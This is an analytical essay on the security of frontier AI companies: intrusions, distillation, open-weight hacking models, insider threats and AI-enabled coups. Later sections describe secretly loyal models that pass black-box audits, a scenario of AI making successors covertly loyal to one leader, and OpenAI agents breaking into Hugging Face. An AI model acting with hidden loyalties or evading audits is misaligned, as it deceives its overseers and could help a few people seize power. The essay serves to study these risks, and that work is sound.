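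The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that neither fully meets SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, which it had little reason to say unless it was true. It added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

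Rosen told the newspaper that the companies would have to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, thinks that in such a close race AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI does seem to be spending more on security. The Indian Express reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure in August.

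The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets roughly the security target that companies say they are aiming at now. Developers who sign this voluntary code must state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who are not working for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. That comes close to SL3, and it goes further only if the developer says it expects state spies.

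The code also excuses a developer from protecting a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is reasonable, since nobody would go to much trouble to steal such a model. But a developer's duty to protect a model can therefore lapse when a competitor releases a more capable one for download.

### What the known intruders reached

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only internal chat channels on Slack that were open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, warned some board members in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

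In the next known intrusion, on 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the company's main internal code repository. The three, Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026), explain in *Hacking OpenAI* that they proposed a single change to the code to prove they had got in. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the intrusion took less than 72 hours and that the researchers stopped short of reading the source code. OpenAI's review found that they had read a limited amount of metadata and some records of past changes, according to C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*. OpenAI says that the repository contains no model weights.

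On 26 October 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral Systems, a young security company, had broken into Anthropic's systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that nobody had reached its source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

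Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and a frightening report is good advertising for its services, as Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings for the *Post*, thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

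No one reported that the intruders took weights in any of these three cases. This is mildly encouraging, because it fits the companies' claim that they guard the weights far more closely than their chat rooms. But the Hacktron team chose to stop where a spy would have kept going, and a spy who succeeded would have had no reason to make it public.

The low cost of the Hacktron break-in is more worrying than what the team took. Infobae reports that the team spent under $3,000 on AI. Three people working for three days on that budget look more like an SL2 operation than an SL3 one, although these three were very skilled. RAND defined its classes by how many experts an attacker could afford, and AI agents now do some of the experts' work. If an attacker with $10,000 can do what used to cost $1 million, a developer can drop a level even though its defences haven't changed.

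Chat messages are worth stealing too, because they can reveal the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this know-how is harder to contain than the model's weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An outsider can pick up some of it from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A state or a rival company could use a stolen training technique to build a strong model of its own sooner, though a lone attacker could do nothing with it.

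Companies other than developers also hold weights. Fireworks AI, an American firm that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, was broken into twice in October 2026. In the first break-in, the intruders reached customers' confidential data and, in some cases, partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Nobody has said that these were frontier models, but every firm that hosts a copy of a model is another place it can be stolen from. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

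### Learning from a model's answers

A company that can't steal a model can still imitate it through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers to many questions and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a security problem when a competitor does it without permission.

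In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which would not look odd for a busy programmer and helps explain why such campaigns are hard to stop. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies. The practice has apparently continued, since Zvi's *AI #193*, from November, names Astra as the new favourite target.

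Training a model on a hosted model's answers can transfer dangerous capabilities, even though the hosted model refuses most requests for help with weapons and the answers collected are mostly harmless. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on answers that a safeguarded frontier model gave, then tested them on hazardous chemistry. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and a frontier model without safeguards. The gains were larger when the frontier model was more capable and when they used more of its answers.

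This weakens the case for filters somewhat, because a filter can block every dangerous answer and still let through the model's underlying general competence. But 60% of the gap remained, and Kaunismaa and colleagues measured written answers, which tend to exaggerate what people can do in a laboratory. An attacker also needs an open-weight model that is already fairly good and enough skill to train it.

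Copying may also become cheaper. Developers usually hide the reasoning a model produces before it answers, partly because a rival could learn more from it than from the answer alone. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move this reasoning from one model to another.

The most reliable protection is to let only trusted users access the model. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, an imitator could not use thousands of fake accounts to collect its outputs. Trusted access therefore slows copying as well as misuse, for as long as the developer is willing to forgo other customers.

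### Models that anyone can download

The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Epoch has since put the general lag at about four months, and AISI estimates four to seven months for hacking.

The models released in 2026 are roughly consistent with that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as a restricted Claude model at finding certain kinds of software flaw, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. Finding flaws is only one part of an attack, so this doesn't mean the two models were equally dangerous.

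Its successor, GLM-5.3, came closer. In August, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, it released the weights less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found the model's safeguards weak. Anthropic is a competitor and has argued for restrictions, but its view of the model's ability roughly matches Z.ai's own.

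The lag between open-weight models and the frontier may be longer for weapons. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks and found that they typically performed somewhere between its mid-range Sonnet models and Mythos, but were often still good enough to cause concern.

An AI governance researcher in Beijing told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

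Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous capability those safeguards had been suppressing. They took two families of older open-weight models, ranging from very small to very large, and removed the refusals. They multiplied each model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it would answer, so a model would score zero if it either knew nothing hazardous or refused every request. The difference between a model's scores before and after the removal grew with its size, because larger models have more hazardous knowledge to expose. A developer that tests its models only with refusals in place will therefore underestimate the danger most for the most capable ones.

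Since nobody can recall published weights, some researchers want to make the model itself resist tampering. One method is "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge, though this mostly suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, applied existing methods to a small model and then trained it on material it was supposed to resist. Under one method, the model's score for reproducing that material rose from 0.03 to 0.26. Their own method, which tries to block the internal routes through which a model would learn the forbidden subject, resisted better than the others. However, they tested it only on standard research questions, and nobody yet knows how well it would resist a skilled team working for months.

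Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data has worked better so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training a set of fairly small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models protected by earlier methods, and were no worse at unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An expert with the right papers could supply it, but a beginner probably wouldn't know which papers to look for.

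Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because the knowledge used in hacking also helps people write and repair ordinary software. It protects the public only if every developer of a strong open-weight model does it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

### What defenders can do with a few months

The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that it is more or less too late to keep capable hacking models away from attackers. Until June, he says, attackers who wanted a capable hacking agent had to use somebody else's service and risk losing their accounts. Now they can run one privately on eight specialised chips, and he expects smaller versions to need even less. By his account, a slightly weaker model that everybody has is much more worrying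 than a restricted one held by a few dozen careful companies.

Those companies did get a head start, though. Whether it was long enough depends on how quickly flaws can be fixed and the fixes installed. As an invented example, suppose an open-weight model arrives 20 weeks after a closed one of similar ability. If the developer takes three weeks to choose and connect its trusted partners, and the partners take another six to find and fix the flaws in a program, users have 11 weeks left to install the new version. A browser that updates itself overnight will easily be updated in time. An organisation that updates its machines once a year, at no particular time, has about a one-in-five chance of doing so within those 11 weeks.

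Even the best-placed defenders may not fix every flaw. Mozilla had early access to Mythos and repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox, yet Zvi reports that GLM-5.3 was later able to compromise the browser. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, or one user who hasn't updated. The repairs may still have made the attack much harder than it would have been in April.

Defenders could make better use of the same lag by starting earlier. A developer can usually tell that a model is becoming dangerous while it is still in training, and could bring in the makers of important software then instead of waiting for the announcement. Publishers of open weights could do the same. Two weeks is very little time, but with a longer delay Z.ai could have let outsiders use the model to look for flaws first. Operators who can't update their equipment could use the months of lag to disconnect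 it from the internet.

There is also a case for optimism in the long run. By the time attackers get this year's model, defenders will have a better one, which they can use to check new software before anybody installs it. Defenders will keep this advantage as long as attackers' models lag behind theirs, at least for software that somebody still maintains.

None of this applies well to biology. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a week, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast, and a government may need years to pass and enforce a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders. A lag of five months is almost useless for such defences unless work on them is already well under way. For the most dangerous biological knowledge, it makes more sense to lengthen the lag by filtering training data and withholding weights, and to start on the slow defences before any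 model makes them urgent.

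## Whether insiders can be stopped

An employee who works with a model already has access to it, so they don't have to steal it, imitate it or wait for somebody to publish one like it. AI developers have borrowed most of their defences against insiders from governments, banks and hospitals, which have worried about untrustworthy staff for much longer. These defences are old, but Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them, and that the field is immature compared with cyber security.

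### What each measure is for

An insider-threat programme combines checks on people with limits on what any one person can do, and each of the usual measures addresses a different failure. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Martin and Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, separates the steps an organisation takes before it trusts someone from those it takes afterwards.

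| Measure | Failure it addresses | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before hiring | Trusting someone whose history should have ruled them out | People who change after they join |
| Monitoring afterwards | Missing a change in a trusted person's behaviour | Staff who know what the monitors look for |
| Least privilege | A job that comes with far more access than it needs | Permissions that pile up over the years |
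| Separation of duties | The same person making a change and checking it | Small teams, where everyone does everything |
| Two-person approval | One person doing something irreversible alone | Colleagues who approve without reading |
| Logging | Nobody knowing afterwards who did what | Logs that nobody reads, or that the culprit can edit |
| A route for concerns | Colleagues who notice something and keep quiet | Fear of being punished for speaking |

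Separation of duties splits a job between people, so the engineer who rewrites a model's instructions can't also deploy the new version. Two-person approval requires a second person to approve a single act, such as copying the weights to another machine.

Least privilege takes the most upkeep. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, so a company has to keep checking who has access to what. Those checks have to cover contractors too, since hobbyists apparently reached Mythos Preview through one.

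Monitoring staff is easier than monitoring customers because there are fewer of them. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and its monitoring flags 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else (the figures are invented). It will flag about 40 innocent people and probably the spy. A security team can discreetly investigate 41 people, which no developer could do with 10,000 customers. But if it does this every few months, some honest employees will get tired of being suspects.

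### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. In 2010 the US Department of Justice, in *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, named Bruce Ivins as the sender and said he had acted alone. Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

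Ivins already had access to anthrax through his job. He had worked at the laboratory since 1980, developed anthrax vaccines, and looked after a flask of spores of the same strain as those in the letters. He could also work alone in the secure rooms at night, which a two-person rule would have prevented.

A court-ordered panel, most of them psychiatrists, later reviewed Ivins's medical records. CBS News reports that he had shown a dangerous side to a psychiatrist about a year before the laboratory hired him. He gave her name on his disclosure forms, but the background investigators never interviewed her or read her notes. The panel concluded that he would have lost his clearance, and with it his access to anthrax, if anyone had known his history.

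Later checks did no better. According to The Washington Times (2011), Ivins left his mental illness off medical forms, and officials didn't follow up on his troubling behaviour. Another CBS News report says that the military granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and that the rules did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009. He lost access to the strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house.

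The police did act on one warning about Ivins. In July 2008 a counsellor outside the Army's security programme heard him threaten to kill his colleagues and told the police, who had him committed to hospital. According to Lawfare, the panel thought that only this had prevented a mass shooting.

Some doubt remains about whether Ivins sent the letters. The FBI spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him. There was never a trial, and ABC News (2011) points out that the panel's chairman had worked as a consultant to the FBI on the case. A National Academies review of the genetic evidence tying the letters to the flask stressed how hard it was to determine the strength of the link. The blog Emptywheel (2011) quotes the reviewers' finding that the flask was not the immediate source. Someone would have had to grow more spores from it first.

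Many other people had access to anthrax at the laboratory, where ProPublica describes security as spotty. Even if one of them sent the letters, the case for better controls is strong, because the laboratory's records were then too poor to identify the culprit, which is a failure of logging rather than screening.

The letters are also one of very few cases in which an insider seems to have used a weapon capable of mass killing, and they killed five people. The sender probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible, since he or she revealed in the letters what they were and told some readers to take penicillin. This apparent restraint is a little reassuring about motive, but it wasn't a result of the security at Fort Detrick.

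### Lessons from guarding uranium

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two American scholars of nuclear security, collected cases like this in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). Its ten lessons are warnings against common mistakes. The first mistake is to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Others are to rely on background checks, expect somebody to act on warning signs, ignore disgruntled staff, and believe that employees follow the security rules. They also warn that insiders may conspire, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her in 1984.

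Insiders can use their knowledge of a security system to evade it. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving engineer at a nuclear plant near Moscow, stole about a kilogram and a half of weapons-grade uranium, a little at a time. He knew that the plant expected to lose a few per cent of its material in processing, and he used this to keep the thefts from showing up in its accounts. No background check would have helped. The police found the uranium by accident when they arrested some of his acquaintances over stolen batteries.

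In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding guards, the natural response to such cases, can make a nuclear site less secure for three reasons. A new guard may turn out to be a thief. Guards who know that others are watching may pay less attention. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as keeping more dangerous material on site.

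Suppose 20 employees can each copy a model's weights without help, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so maliciously in a given year (these figures are also invented). The chance that at least one does is about 2%. If the company gives 30 more people the same access to watch the first 20, the chance rises to about 5%, unless the watchers stop enough thefts to offset the added risk.

If a second person must approve each request, however, a thief among the original 20 needs a partner. If he has a one-in-20 chance of finding a colleague who is corrupt or doesn't read what she approves, the 2% risk falls to about 0.1%. So Sagan's argument counts against giving more people access in the name of security, but not against requiring each of them to get approval. His point about inattention still applies, because someone who approves 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

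### Three cases at AI companies

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large models, and gave him the confidential documents he needed. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of them to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He spent five of those months in China, where he met investors on behalf of a start-up. The original indictment, described in the department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleged that he disguised the files to get them past Google's leak-detection system, and that a colleague later scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he were at work.

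A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The theft counts stood. He was sentenced to one day less than a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026), and is appealing.

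At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that a great many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material (Infobae, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). The jury didn't accept this as a defence. If it was true, it is rather damning of Google's security, because least privilege had failed before Ding copied anything.

The second case is an allegation that has not yet gone to trial. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, with trying to intercept conversations. KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that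 the room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had filmed him near it about six times, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television.

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. But the complaint doesn't allege spying, and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. A judge refused him bail in October, but he was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). His lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case.

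If the allegation is true, the company's software controls would not have stopped the recording, because a recorder in a meeting room does not use the network. OpenAI says its own models helped it understand the device and work out who had planted it. This is some evidence that AI can help with investigations, although a person had to find the device first.

The third case is clumsy sabotage. In May 2025 somebody, apparently an employee, changed the instructions that steer Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated things. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised more checks and began publishing Grok's instructions so that outsiders could inspect them.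 xAI didn't say what had happened to whoever was responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode that February (The Decoder, 2025). A review can't stop insiders if staff can skip it. The public noticed the change in May within hours because Grok kept raising the subject with users. Ordinary users would be much less likely to notice if someone quietly weakened a safeguard against weapons questions.

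None of these cases involved mass harm or the theft of model weights. Ding wanted to build a business, and whoever changed Grok's instructions seems to have wanted to make a political point. The cases show that AI companies hire people who will abuse their access, and that such people can get past a leak detector or a review. They don't show that any employee wants to kill large numbers of people, or how often insiders succeed, because the cases exclude any employee who copied something valuable and was never caught.

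### What staff can reach

Insiders pose a greater risk of catastrophe than these cases suggest, because they may be able to use models that nobody else can. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public ones. OpenAI was running models without those safeguards when its agents broke into Hugging Face. An employee with access to such a model could get its help with a weapon without needing a jailbreak.

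The protections against theft don't cover an employee who asks the model a dangerous question. A limit on outbound data may stop him from sending out 700 gigabytes of weights, but the answer to his question could fit on one page. He could also ask months before the public release, when defenders have not yet repaired the flaws that the model can find and no other developer has a model as good.

Very few employees are likely to want a massacre. If one person in a million does, a company with 5,000 staff has about a 0.5% chance of employing at least one. But a group that wants a massacre could pay an employee for access without telling him why. He might believe he is helping a rival company, and he usually couldn't control what the buyer did with the access. This route is probably more likely, so measures against ordinary espionage also reduce the risk of mass harm.

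A company can reduce the risk of insider misuse by letting only a few people use unrestricted models, recording what they ask, and having someone outside their team read the records. The monitoring OpenAI built to catch misbehaving Astra agents might also reveal a misbehaving engineer, if the engineer can't alter the records.

American law requires little of this. Transformer reports that California makes the largest developers send the state regular, confidential assessments of the risks from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for the developers' safety practices. One adviser in the governor's emergency office reviews the assessments. From 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

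Employees at OpenAI had been complaining about internal access since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Three people also said that staff often modified the isolated environments in which they tested new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security.

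OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository holds only part of its code and no model weights. It also said that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. The complaint and the reply may both be true, but of different years. The Hacktron break-in in July, which reached the main repository through employees' accounts, supports the complaint that too many people had access to too much.

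### Which insiders a developer promises to stop

RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), which the leading developers are said to be near, is supposed to withstand an insider. But a company can define "insider" narrowly. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended the security standard that the model had to meet. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning people who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. It also excluded insiders working for a state.

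Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it could be a large share. The exclusion does cover the people best placed to take the weights. But Anthropic introduced controls at the same time that would hinder them, such as limits on outbound data and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A company might reasonably hesitate to promise that these controls would stop an expert who works with the system every day.

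Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and it now relies largely on published safety goals and regular risk reports. In the August report, Anthropic admitted that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders, so the gap remains. Admitting the weakness is better than writing a standard that excludes it, but it does not make the weights safer. It is not yet clear how much protection against the most privileged insiders will satisfy regulators under the European code of practice, which Anthropic has signed.

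### What tighter control would cost

In 1943, the leaders of the atomic bomb project disagreed about how freely its scientists should share information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own work required. Robert Oppenheimer held weekly talks at Los Alamos in which scientists discussed one another's problems, because he thought they would solve them faster that way, and they probably did. But Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos scientist who had passed his security checks, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

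Secrecy had dangers too. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing material in ways that could have set off a nuclear reaction, because nobody had told them what it was for. The physicist Richard Feynman went there to insist that the staff be told. An AI company that keeps its teams' research secret from each other could likewise leave a safety team unaware of what another team's model can do.

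AI developers mostly side with Oppenheimer in favoring open discussion among researchers. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because free discussion can lead to breakthroughs. The case for restricting information has become stronger as the secrets have become more valuable and AI agents have made them easier to find. But researchers can still discuss most ideas freely while very few of them have access to the weights or to models without safeguards.

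The same goes for speed. If every experiment needed an approval that took an hour, a researcher who ran one a day would lose about an eighth of her working time, and a rival without the rule would gain on her. Copying a complete set of weights to a new place happens much less often, so an hour's delay there would barely slow the work. Will DePue's remark that AI leaders can't sacrifice speed for security is a more persuasive objection to requiring approval for every experiment than to requiring it for copying weights.

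Whistleblowing is harder to reconcile with security. A system that flags employees for copying confidential documents will flag both spies and people collecting evidence that the company has hidden a danger. Security staff can fairly reply that they cannot read motives, and that a document given to a newspaper also reaches foreign governments.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He had shared a security memo with board members the year before, and he said that this warning was part of the reason he was dismissed. OpenAI denied this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissal may have discouraged other employees from raising concerns.

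The usual compromise is to give employees a protected way to raise concerns. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Honest employees can then report a concern without publishing anything. Protected reporting also helps against ordinary insider threats, since colleagues are often the first to notice that someone has changed.

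But official routes work only if somebody acts on the complaints. OpenAI employees took theirs to the company's leaders and board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The public knows this because five people talked to a reporter, presumably without permission. A company that stopped every leak would have stopped that one too. And an employee who complains internally about the chief executive may find that the complaint ends up with him.

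## What happens when the people in charge are the danger

Access control in an AI company or an army enforces a list of permissions, so it can't stop someone who has authority over the list. A chief executive, a general or a head of state usually has that authority. In the same way, a hospital director who wants the drugs in a locked cabinet can tell the pharmacist to issue him a badge, and replace her if she refuses.

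Such leaders have mostly been restrained by their dependence on other people, any of whom might refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Good security reduces the number of people who can do that. For example, a consultant worried about spies would probably recommend cutting the number of people who can see how a company uses its strongest model from 200 to ten. If each of them has a 5% chance of exposing a serious abuse (an invented figure), that cut takes exposure from almost certain to about 40% likely.

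### Why seizing power takes so many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other members of an elite took power by force or the threat of force. There are also executive coups, in which a leader already in office gradually disables the courts, legislators and officials who limit him.

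A military coup depends less on firepower than on convincing every soldier that the plotters have already won, Davidson said in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. No soldier wants to fight his own army or end up on the losing side, so the plotters seize a radio station, announce their victory and hope that no one contradicts them. A tenth of the army can win this way because the rest don't know that most of their colleagues also disapprove of the coup.

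Even so, the plotters must find that tenth, and afterwards they need officials and workers to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana where the new rulers handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied.

In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out and that he hadn't done it. Yoon disputes this account. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April.

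### How AI could take the helpers' place

A machine in that commander's position might have obeyed. Forethought argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with systems loyal to one leader, and that this could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one example, a rival power threatens war and the army urgently needs robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he commands the armed forces. The designers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict.

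A leader could also have AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to do this. Once AI does most of the company's research, he could have it pass the loyalty on to later models without involving any human engineers. An army might then buy weapons that those models designed.

Having the only copy of a much stronger model would help a few people seize power even if no army used AI weapons. They would have better help with hacking, weapons design and political strategy than anyone else in the country. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. An executive could ask for unmonitored use by saying it makes him more productive, and a president could cite national security.

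Forethought combines all of this in a story set in 2030, when the US government puts frontier AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus. Its director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears Pentagon officials will misuse the technology, so he has the systems make their successors secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of everyone else. The army deploys drones and tanks loyal to Reeves, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House.

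Reeves doesn't start out wanting to be a dictator, which makes him more believable than most fictional villains. But the story requires AI that surpasses top human experts, a heavily automated army, and a project so far ahead that nobody can check its work. Forethought acknowledges that none of these exists yet, but wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI that capable was plausible within five or ten years.

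### The suspects on Amodei's list

Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group. The companies have the models, computing power and expertise, and some could try to influence hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

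He imagines a government with "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", and AI that monitors everyone's communications and produces personalised propaganda. He wants legal limits on AI surveillance, even in democracies, and strict controls on chip exports. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is inadequate for AI companies, and wants them to promise publicly not to stockpile weapons or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

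These remedies partly conflict. Keeping chips from China would hinder the first threat on Amodei's list but strengthen the last, American companies. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* also objects that he treats the commercial race as beyond human control, when leaders like him choose to take part. Amodei has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has fallen to a few people, "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026), and he could do more than most people to change that.

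### What auditors can find

Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), say that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models that then pass "black-box" audits, in which the auditor can question the model but can't look inside it.

They also mention a model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This sounds like Grok 4, which users caught in July 2025 looking up Elon Musk's posts. The behavior wasn't much of a secret, since the searches appeared on screen. xAI treated it as a fault and corrected it. If xAI's account is right, a model can defer to its owner without anyone intending it.

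In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made small models loyal to a particular politician and tested whether this loyalty could be detected. The models behaved normally until a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. In about 70% of test conversations, the models then encouraged the user to act. They almost never did so to benefit other politicians.

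Lamerton and Roger audited the models with five black-box techniques, each at several levels of inside knowledge. When the questions drew only on the knowledge that models can be secretly loyal, no technique detected anything. Adding knowledge of the circumstances that set off the behaviour didn't help. Once the questions also drew on the politician's identity, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most techniques did worse. An automated auditing program couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either.

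A real auditor would have to guess whom the model served. With 100 suspects, 100 possible circumstances and 20 test conversations for each combination, she would need 200,000 conversations. Many results would also be hard to interpret, because ordinary models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

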